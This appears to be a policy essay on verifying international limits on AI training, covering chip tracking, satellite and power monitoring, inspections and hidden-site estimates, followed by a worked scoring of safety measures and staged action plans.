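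Limits on the use of AI in research are even harder to check. An AI uses chips in much the same way whether it is planning an experiment or drafting a customer's letter, so a person or software has to read what the models write. Many companies already screen their models' work for forbidden uses. Scher thinks they could easily screen for AI research too, but would struggle to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered every chip.

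### Seven methods and their lead times

The lead times here are rough estimates and assume that governments want the method to work.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | A secret project of any size | Small, loyal teams | Few, if reports stay narrow | Weeks |
| Chip sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Where the chips are now and what they do | Customers and orders | Months |
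| Satellite and power data | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Smaller sites, and the work inside any site | Few | None for satellites, months for power records |
| Declared data centres | Gaps between a country's own account and other evidence | Anything left off the list that nobody finds | Location and size of sites | Months |
| Inspectors on site | Forbidden training and research in places they can enter | Places they don't know about | Potentially everything | Months |
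| Checks on running chips | Training disguised as other work | Chips outside the system | Few, if the design is sound | One to three years |
| Features built into chips | Where a chip is and what it computes | Older chips | Few, if the chip is secure | About five years |

Whistleblowing can start before other checks because it needs no new technology. A US programme for people who report financial crime pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for people who report secret AI projects, perhaps with asylum for their families.

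Whether whistleblowers would expose a violation depends on how many people know about it. If each of them independently has a 1 per cent chance of coming forward within a year, a project with 200 staff has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed in that time, and one with 20 staff has an 18 per cent chance. Automated research would let a project manage with fewer people, so whistleblowing becomes less reliable as the danger grows. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages or follow payments, but they may be unable to show other governments their evidence without revealing how they got it.

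Sales records cover most of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the specialized memory they need. But sales records don't show how buyers use their chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme to find out.

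Satellite images can show the cooling equipment that large AI sites need. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building, while a one-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hotel or hospital. Images can also help check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found inconsistencies between the announcements and the activity on the ground.

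### What outsiders could tell about Horinger

A study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia shows how far these methods can go without the owner's help. For Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the site's computing power in four steps:

1. They looked for the buildings that could hold AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they excluded it.
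2. They measured the cooling units on the four buildings that remained and calculated how much heat the units could remove. This gave a capacity of 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and colour distortions in the images that meant fans were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be working.
4. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale.

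They concluded that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90 per cent confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s.

The interval is wide because nobody outside can see the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page also relies on a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area are occupied, and if that figure is wrong, the total is wrong too. Horinger was easy to find because construction began after an official ceremony. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search of company announcements, news, databases and satellite images, and a secret site would appear in few of those.

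This rough estimate is enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, and later images could show whether Huawei was adding buildings while an agreement forbade it. The estimate can't show whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

### Inside the data centre

To check that an agreement is kept, governments first need each other's cooperation. Each country would list its large data centres and the chips in them. The list is useful even if nobody fully trusts it, because leaving out a large data centre would itself violate the agreement, whatever its chips were being used for.

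Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) found that most of the methods it studied needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace the missing technology. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work says such visits could begin almost immediately.

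Counting chips doesn't show inspectors what the chips are being used for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would station inspectors at training sites to verify that the code uses only approved techniques. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and proposes "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of computing jobs. They could examine the largest jobs first and limit how long AI agents work without supervision. Whole-lab inspection is the only quick method that could enforce a rule on AI doing research, but it works only in companies the inspectors know about.

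Devices could take over some of this work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests one of the least intrusive, a power meter outside the chips, and shows that it can detect training hidden among declared work for customers. The best disguise the researchers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93 per cent more computation to get the same result. A three-month run would therefore take nearly six months on the same chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) looks for hidden training in telemetry, the operating data that computers already record.

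Governments could also make training difficult on chips meant for serving customers. Training usually sends far more data between servers than answering text questions does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that with a year's notice, governments could securely disconnect the fastest cables between server racks or install devices that limit the flow of data. It also rates two checks as probably feasible in that time: re-running a sample of a model's answers, and testing whether the declared work accounts for the computing power or memory in use.

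The two sides must decide whose computers to use for re-running work. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side supply computers it trusts and that they compare results under controls that keep the data confidential. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers would probably need less than two years to design and test a tamper-resistant processor that attaches to existing chips. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a full system for data centres should be possible "within a few years" with serious effort. It would need special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides had verified.

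Features built into the chips could eventually give the most detailed view. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that some technical problems are unsolved and that one side may not trust the suppliers. Owners might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

### Could a secret training run go unnoticed?

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and one country secretly attempts a run of exactly that size. The number of chips it needs is:

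chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second if it runs at half its maximum 8-bit speed. Cottier and Bye rate Nvidia's newer B300 at about 2.5 H100s. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so the run needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 5,100 chips

If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses two kilowatts, the site draws about 10 megawatts. A violator willing to take longer could use a smaller site.

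| Length of the run | B300 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5,100 | 10 megawatts |
| 6 months | 2,500 | 5 megawatts |
| 12 months | 1,300 | 2.5 megawatts |

The three-month site is at the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and the others are below it. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that if a country actively hides a site, nobody can rule out one several times larger than any of these.

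Other records wouldn't settle whether the hidden site exists. Its 5,100 chips are about half a per cent of the million or so that may be unaccounted for. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, to which the hidden site would add less than 0.05 per cent. It also notes that published estimates of the Chinese total differ by a factor of 15. Even at Horinger, the top of the confidence interval is 60,000 H100s above the central estimate, more than four times the hidden site's capacity.

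Several imperfect methods together are more likely to find a hidden site than any one of them alone. If satellites have a 50 per cent chance of finding it, sales records 20 per cent, and whistleblowers or spies 50 per cent, and their failures are unrelated, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

A hidden Chinese site would be easier to find if it used Chinese chips, because they draw more power for the same computation. At Horinger, the equivalent of one H100 draws about 2.1 kilowatts, so the same three-month run would need about 27 megawatts. If the United States offered China better chips in return for limits on training, China could use them to build a smaller hidden site, unless inspectors kept track of the chips.

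The hidden run also matters less in a short agreement than in a long one. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could do three months of the hidden site's work in about a day. Confirming that the largest known sites have stopped is therefore much more important in a 90-day freeze than finding every small one, though small sites can't be ignored in an agreement meant to last ten years.

### How better algorithms shrink the hidden site

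As algorithms improve, the same result takes less computing power. The estimate behind the draft treaty is that the amount needed falls to about a third each year. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, it would fall to about a ninth each year. The table shows the size of the hidden site needed to match the original three-month run.

| Time since the agreement | Threefold yearly improvement | Ninefold yearly improvement |
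|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,100 chips, 10 megawatts | 5,100 chips, 10 megawatts |
| One year | 1,700 chips, 3.4 megawatts | 570 chips, 1.1 megawatts |
| Two years | 570 chips, 1.1 megawatts | 63 chips, 0.13 megawatts |

At the faster pace, a site large enough that satellites might find it would shrink within two years to little more than the size of a shipping container. Better chips would shrink it further. A ban on research would slow this process. Scher guesses that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Effort may fall by less if a government is running the secret project.

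The choice of limit matters as much as the passage of time. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which cap training runs at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A three-month run at the highest cap needs about 51,000 B300 chips and 100 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide. A run of the same length at the lowest cap, proposed in the draft by Scher and colleagues, needs about 51 chips. A strict limit leaves a wider margin of safety but is almost impossible to enforce by searching for the buildings that house the chips.

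Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones does. But if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to find the existing hidden chips only once. This is a reason to begin an inventory early, even before governments agree on what to limit. Each year of delay adds more untracked chips and makes any given number of them more dangerous.

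### When inspectors can help spies

The quickest ways to inspect a data centre also reveal the most. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) explains that an inspector checking a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. In a crisis, an enemy could use that information to choose targets. Analysts with better AI could also extract more from old inspection data than anyone expected when it was collected.

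AI Frontiers replies that inspection would change little because secrets already leak from AI companies through departing staff, bribery and hacking. This is a fair point about research methods, since companies can't yet keep out the most capable states. The argument is less convincing for military work, and it would be weaker if companies reached the highest security levels. An inspector with permission to read everything would also have more time than a thief to find the valuable material.

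Whether inspections are worth the risk to the leader depends on how long the agreement lasts. Suppose a leader is eight months ahead, and its rival learns enough from inspections to cut the lead to five. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the agreement collapses and the race resumes, the leader expects to lose 1.2 months of its lead. That is a large loss for a 90-day freeze but a small one for a two-year slowdown.

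Governments can limit what inspections reveal by giving inspectors only what they need. In one of the methods Scher describes, software reviews a company's code and reports only possible violations, so foreign inspectors don't have to read the code. Daley would also let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends confining inspections to the largest clusters. It cites the arms agreements of the early 1970s, which relied on satellites and other intelligence after the Soviet Union objected to inspectors. Those methods could verify a freeze on building new large data centres, but not a limit on AI research.

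The rules also have to stop governments from using employee monitoring or search warrants against political opponents or lawful research at home.

### A rough system in a year or a sound one in five

The methods that protect secrets best mostly take longer to develop. A rough system of declared sites, inspectors, satellites and whistleblowers could be working by the end of 2027 if the American and Chinese governments wanted it. A sound one, with secure devices and chips that both sides had tested, might be ready at the end of 2031.

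Suppose the rough system would catch half of all serious cheating and the sound one 90 per cent, and that either is useful only if it is in place before AI research is automated. The combined forecast used earlier gives a 70 per cent chance that the rough system would be in time, so its expected catch is 35 per cent of serious cheating (0.7 × 50). To match that, the sound system would need a 39 per cent chance of being in time. The same forecast gives only a 48 per cent chance that AI research will not yet be automated at the end of 2028. That chance would be lower by the time the sound system is ready three years later, so the rough one looks better. Someone who expects much slower progress would reach the opposite conclusion.

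Governments can use a rough verification system while engineers develop a sound one. If the rough system makes a slowdown possible, it also gives the engineers more time. AI Frontiers points out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand for more than two decades.

Rough checks can still do harm. A government that trusts them too much might give up its lead while its rival cheats. They can also raise false alarms. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 data centres in China, and if a check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each month, inspectors would have about ten false accusations to resolve. An agreement therefore needs a quick way to investigate an alarm before either side responds. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever used that right.

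Governments have to judge how much cheating they are willing to risk, because testing can't settle that question. Daley notes that the numbers of inspections the Americans and Soviets argued over in 1963 were political judgements. Opponents of a complete test ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and whether the risk was acceptable was again a matter of judgement. AI negotiators could expect similar arguments about every conceivable hidden site. They would do better to agree first on a standard, such as a 90 per cent chance of finding a 10-megawatt site within 60 days, and then test whether their methods meet it.

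Such tests can start before there is a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. A funder could pay for an exercise in 2027 at an ordinary commercial data centre, where one team tries to hide a small training run and another tries to find it. Both teams would then report what the second team detected, how long it took and what else it learned about the owner.

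## Putting the measures in order: a worked example

A funder could spend the money for a trial inspection on evaluators, security or a campaign for a state law instead. Choosing between them requires comparing very different measures on one scale. The example below does this for five measures, using invented numbers. Readers can replace any they disagree with and redo the calculation.

### Five measures and their scores

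The table gives the chance that each measure would be in force in each period and its effect once in force. Outside assessment of AI companies has an effect of 1, so a measure with an effect of 4 does four times as much good as assessment alone.

| Measure | Before 2029 | 2029 to 2032 | 2033 to 2036 | After 2036 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company assessments | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1 |
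| Security against criminals | 70% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 2 |
| Security against leading states | 15% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 4 |
| A company or state pacing rule | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| A verified treaty | 10% | 30% | 45% | 50% | 8 |

Measures with shorter lead times generally start with higher chances. Assessments start at 90 per cent because evaluators already work inside one company and can finish a study in weeks. Protection against states starts at 15 per cent because the necessary buildings and chips may not exist until 2028 or 2029.

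The effects are guesses, though published plans support their order. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates how the time available for safety work depends on political will: about 10 years with strong international cooperation, one to three years with a determined US government, and two to nine months if a leading company uses only its own lead. By those estimates, a treaty would provide at least three times as long as a national slowdown, yet the table gives it only twice the effect. That is reasonable if the first year or two of a slowdown are the most useful. Someone who thinks safety will take many years of work, as Lifland does, should give the treaty a higher number.

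Multiplying a measure's chance by its effect gives its score for one period. For all four periods together, the planner weights each score using the shares from Levin's essay in Multiplier, which were 44, 24, 19 and 13 per cent. For the treaty:

0.44 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 2.4 + 0.19 × 3.6 + 0.13 × 4 ≈ 2.13

These shares already include Levin's extra weight for early work. Using them here doesn't double-count that weight, because each measure has the same effect in every period.

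| Measure | Score before 2029 | Rank | Score over all periods | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company assessments | 0.9 | 3 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Security against criminals | 1.4 | 1 | 1.66 | 3 |
| Security against leading states | 0.6 | 5 | 1.92 | 2 |
| A company or state pacing rule | 1.2 | 2 | 1.55 | 4 |
| A verified treaty | 0.8 | 4 | 2.13 | 1 |

### Why the order changes

The treaty and protection against states would do a lot of good but take a long time, so they gain most when later years count. Assessments gain almost nothing, because they are nearly certain to be available from the start. The pacing rule gains little, its chance rising only from 30 to 50 per cent, because politics holds it back more than time does.

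Forethought doubts that short timelines deserve extra weight, so it makes sense to try the milder multipliers too, which give the years before 2029 a share of only 24 per cent. The measures stay in the same order, and the treaty's lead over security against criminals grows.

Giving the early years more weight changes the order. Levin's calculation puts 15 per cent of decision importance before 2029. If that share rises to about 24 per cent, and the other periods shrink in proportion, security against criminals ranks above security against states. At about 34 per cent, it also ranks above the treaty and comes first. Levin wrote in June, before METR's study of Anthropic, so someone convinced by the study may already put the share above one or both of these thresholds.

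The treaty's first place also depends on its guessed effect of 8. It would fall to second with an effect of 7 and to third with an effect of 6.

### When one measure needs another

The scores so far treat each measure separately. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises Google's 2025 safety plan for depending on at least eight conditions, because the plan could fail if any one of them does not hold. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is only 43 per cent. The essay favours conditions that a plan can meet in more than one way.

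A treaty has conditions too. Suppose no treaty is possible without company assessments, because governments would have no trusted way to tell what a model can do. Dropping assessments then loses their own score and the treaty's:

- before 2029, 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7
- over all periods, 0.93 + 2.13 ≈ 3.1

No other measure costs as much to drop, so assessments now rank first on either view of the timeline, up from third and fifth.

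The assumption is probably too strong, because governments could verify a freeze on building large data centres by satellite, without evaluators. If only half of the possible treaties need assessments, dropping assessments loses 1.3 before 2029 and 2.0 overall. That puts them second in both columns, still much higher than they would rank on their own score.

Verification also needs security. Scher and Thiergart explain that when one country tests another's model, the developer must protect the weights and the evaluator the test questions. They consider secure methods for basic tests nearly solved in theory, but warn that existing chips may not keep out the attackers that matter. They also expect that evaluation science must improve substantially before tests can give strong guarantees under an agreement. Baker and colleagues add that avoiding dangerous leaks has been politically crucial to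 verification in the past. A government may refuse to sign even a treaty it wants if it expects inspections to expose its companies' weights.

Slowdowns also depend on security, because a rival can avoid the delay through theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a fully automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Suppose a pacing rule does only half as much good when the weights lack protection against leading states. Its overall score then falls from 1.55 to 1.20. If nobody builds that protection, the score falls to 0.78. Protection against states therefore adds 0.42 to the pacing rule's score, on top of its own score of 1.92.

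Before 2029 the same link adds only 0.09, since the protection would rarely be ready. A planner who expects automated research in 2027 should therefore not delay a pacing rule until security is good enough. Over a longer period, though, neglecting security would waste much of the rule's value. Theft could also undermine a treaty. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement and secret state projects in member countries as two threats to their draft, and a stolen model would give either one a head start.

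### When one measure harms another

Some measures make others harder. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) compares two routes through the arrival of very powerful AI. The first is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which needs public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology. The second is a fallback if the race continues, in which the most safety-minded companies stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts and spend that time on alignment. For this to work, those companies need to be well ahead and have good safety teams.

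Alexander objects to people who urge careful companies to stop alone, and their employees to resign, with no plan for what happens if everyone else continues. This could lose the fallback while adding almost nothing to the chance of a global pause. In the table's terms, such a campaign might raise the treaty's score slightly but lower the value of everything that depends on a careful company being in the lead.

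In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a company can pause conditionally. It would stop its capability research, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, it would resume training. A company with a six-month lead that tried this for a month would risk about a sixth of that lead and would still have its safety team.

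Irving's version answers most of the objection, but it relies on a judgement that companies may make badly. As Irving acknowledges, the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals will do, which companies don't usually do. It would help if the company announced in advance when it will decide and what would count as a rival following.

Alexander's fallback is also hard to time. The company saves its lead for the last possible moment, when AI is most useful for alignment research, so it has to recognise that moment. If its measurements are as rough as METR's at Anthropic, it should probably start using the lead earlier than the ideal date.

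### What the scores leave out

The most important decision about a pacing rule is which one to adopt, so each rule needs its own estimate. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research would delay full automation by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week delay to its next pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Giving both rules an effect of 4 would hide the difference between them.

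The estimated chances of adoption may be too high. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives the example of screening synthetic DNA orders so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Experts have long recommended this screening, it costs relatively little, and the Trump administration mentions it in its AI action plan, but it is still not compulsory. If an uncontroversial measure can go unadopted for that long, a 10 per cent chance of a verified treaty before 2029 looks optimistic. Halving the treaty's chance in every period cuts its score to 1.07 and moves it from first place to fourth.

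The scores also describe whole measures, but a funder adds only a little to one of them. A grant that raises the treaty's chance by one percentage point in every period adds 0.08. If the same money would raise the chance of protection against states by three points, it would add 0.12 and be better spent there, even though the treaty has the higher score.

Diminishing returns are clearest for assessments. Making them certain in every period would raise their own score only from 0.93 to 1. Their first place in the calculation with dependence is therefore a reason never to let them lapse, but perhaps not to double their budget. Extra money would do more if it improved assessments, for example by getting results to decision-makers sooner.

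Finally, the scores can't be summed to get the value of adopting every measure, since a treaty and a state law might restrict the same few companies. The calculation is most useful for ruling options out. None of the variations above gives a good reason to abandon assessments or postpone basic security, so a planner can proceed with both while still debating the other measures.

### Plans for 3, 12 and 36 months

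For someone starting in December 2026, the three dates fall in March 2027, December 2027 and December 2029. Each plan begins with the measures that can work soonest and starts the slow ones early enough to help if there is more time.

| | By March 2027 | By December 2027 | By December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Admit evaluators to each model when staff first use it; cut access to weights; adopt a waiting period | Finish protection against criminals; agree on pacing triggers with other companies | Be able to switch to protection against states within six months |
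| Government | Say what companies must report about automated research; test the US-China incident channel | Put a pacing law in force; start a chip inventory; hold a trial inspection | Bring a first verified limit into force; open secure data centres |
| Funder | Secure the evaluators' budgets; pay for legislative experts and draft freeze agreements | Pay for tests of verification; train more evaluators | Support secure verification devices and work on later scenarios |
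| Individual | Join a project that can use existing skills | Move if the project has influenced no decision | Reconsider longer training |

**A company** doesn't need to invent much in the first three months. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, SaferAI gives Anthropic the highest overall safety score of any AI company, at 35 per cent, while a company that copied the best practices in the industry would score 59 per cent. The company could also immediately start completing a risk assessment whenever it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, which Amodei has proposed requiring by law.

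By the end of the year it should have written down how it would use its lead, including which alignment experiments come first, who can stop training, and what result would allow training to resume. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A statement like that becomes useful to outsiders when the company says what evidence would persuade it.

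**A government** can start by gathering information. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) sets out three urgent tasks for policymakers: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer or limit an explosion in AI progress, and preparing for its effects. It finds that current reporting rules either don't cover AI that companies use only for their own research or don't specify which figures to report. Officials could draft a list of figures within three months, although making reporting compulsory may take longer. They could also pay outside groups to build the capacity to take these measurements.

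The diplomatic work should begin just as early, even though its results come last. If automation comes in 2027, the government will have the tested incident channel to work with, and if it comes in 2031, three years of joint exercises could lead to an agreement.

**A funder** should protect the evaluators first. Other measures rely on them, and an evaluator that depends on AI companies for its budget will find it hard to criticise those companies. After that, the best grants are probably to small teams working to a deadline. Experts need to work on the details of California's bills before April, and officials need draft agreements before a crisis. Slow projects still deserve some money, because the periods after 2028 carry more than half the weight even with Levin's multipliers.

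**An individual** can usually do most by starting with the skills they have. By Levin's figures, going straight to work is better than taking a master's degree, and Levin has been on leave from a master's programme and probably won't return. But Levin also calls a degree a fairly flexible investment, since it is very useful if the decisive events don't happen before 2029. Research aimed at later scenarios is a riskier way to spend the same two years, because the researcher has to guess what kind of AI people will be building by then.

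Jurkovic wants people inside AI companies to push for more computing power for safety, and for keeping models' written reasoning readable even where that reduces performance. Job candidates also have some influence. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, but candidates lose nothing by telling a company why they turned it down.

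### What should change the plan

Kokotajlo and colleagues intend to revise their forecasts every quarter, and a planner could review priorities on the same schedule. Fixed dates reduce the temptation to react to every new chart. At each review, the planner should consider several kinds of evidence, since any one kind can be misleading.

| What to watch | Sign of less time | Sign of more time |
|---|---|---|
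| Anthropic's pace | Still accelerating in mid-2027 | Fast but steady |
| Other companies | Similar speed-ups at Google and OpenAI | AI writes the code but progress doesn't speed up |
| AI's help to programmers | Keeps doubling on schedule | Levels off |
| Work that needs judgement | Staff start using research plans and tests that AI designed | AI still designs useless tests and struggles to run a business |
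| Politics | None of the slower measures advances | Companies or governments agree to slow down |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests tracking both the share of research contributions that AI makes and how fast algorithms become more efficient. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise combines task-level figures, such as the share of experiments that AI agents set up, with the overall pace of progress. A planner needs both because AI can write most of a company's code while progress stays steady, as Google's October figures show.

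The measure of help to programmers comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They take the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, subtract one, and estimate how quickly the result doubles. Subtracting one makes no help count as zero, so going from three to five times as fast counts as a doubling, from 2 to 4. They prefer this measure to METR's time horizon for forecasting automated coding, partly because it is unclear whether any time horizon would be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers. But estimates of the speed-up often rely on staff's own reports about themselves.

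Missed predictions are evidence too, but a planner should account for how forecasts usually err. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18. So if a company's six-month prediction comes true a year late, that is weak evidence of a slowdown. However, 18 months is a short record, and forecasts could err in the opposite direction over the next 18.

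The two crossing points calculated above can serve as triggers. If the evidence raises the share of decision importance that falls before 2029 past 24 per cent, the planner moves people from protection against states to protection against criminals. Past 34 per cent, the planner also gives up the slow parts of the treaty and concentrates on a short freeze. Evidence of slower progress allows later deadlines and strengthens the case for secure chips and permanent institutions, but it doesn't change the order of the five measures.

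Political news can matter as much as technical news. If talks between Washington and Beijing raised the treaty's chance before 2029 from 10 to 20 per cent, its score for that period would double to 1.6, overtaking that of security against criminals. If California's bills failed and companies withdrew their offers, cutting the pacing rule's chance from 30 to 10 per cent, its score would drop from 1.2 to 0.4, the lowest of the five.

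*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a range of metrics for this kind of tracking but leaves the question of how to respond to different degrees of automation to future work. A planner who only collects the figures will end up arguing about the response after a trigger has been reached, when there may be little time to decide. Each trigger should therefore have an action and a named person responsible for it, both agreed in advance.

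### Signs that a plan is failing

A plan can fail even when its forecast is right. One sign of failure is that evaluators get access but deliver their findings too late. METR judged in November that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. If the same thing happens with the next generation, the company needs faster assessments or a lower threshold, and more studies on the old schedule won't help.

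Another sign is a company weakening a promise under pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central safety pledge on the same day news broke that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing the company to give the military unrestrained use of its AI, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, but it is still a reason to lower the estimated chance that any measure relying only on a company's promise will work, and to put more effort into law.

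Approval without action is harder to notice because it feels like progress. A bill can gain sponsors, or a treaty can be praised in speeches, while the first binding step is repeatedly postponed. A planner can guard against this by recording an expected date for each step and recalculating the score when a date slips. For example, if SB 27 hasn't passed with an urgency clause by 1 April 2027, its supporters should recalculate its score using the later starting date and return to the companies for a voluntary version.

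A plan is also in trouble if the developer has no way to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government running its own AGI project keep checking whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and remain able to turn away from rapid development if it isn't. A private company could apply the same test each quarter. If its safety team can't name a result that would make the company stop, or if stopping has become too expensive to consider, its managers should treat that as seriously as a failed evaluation.
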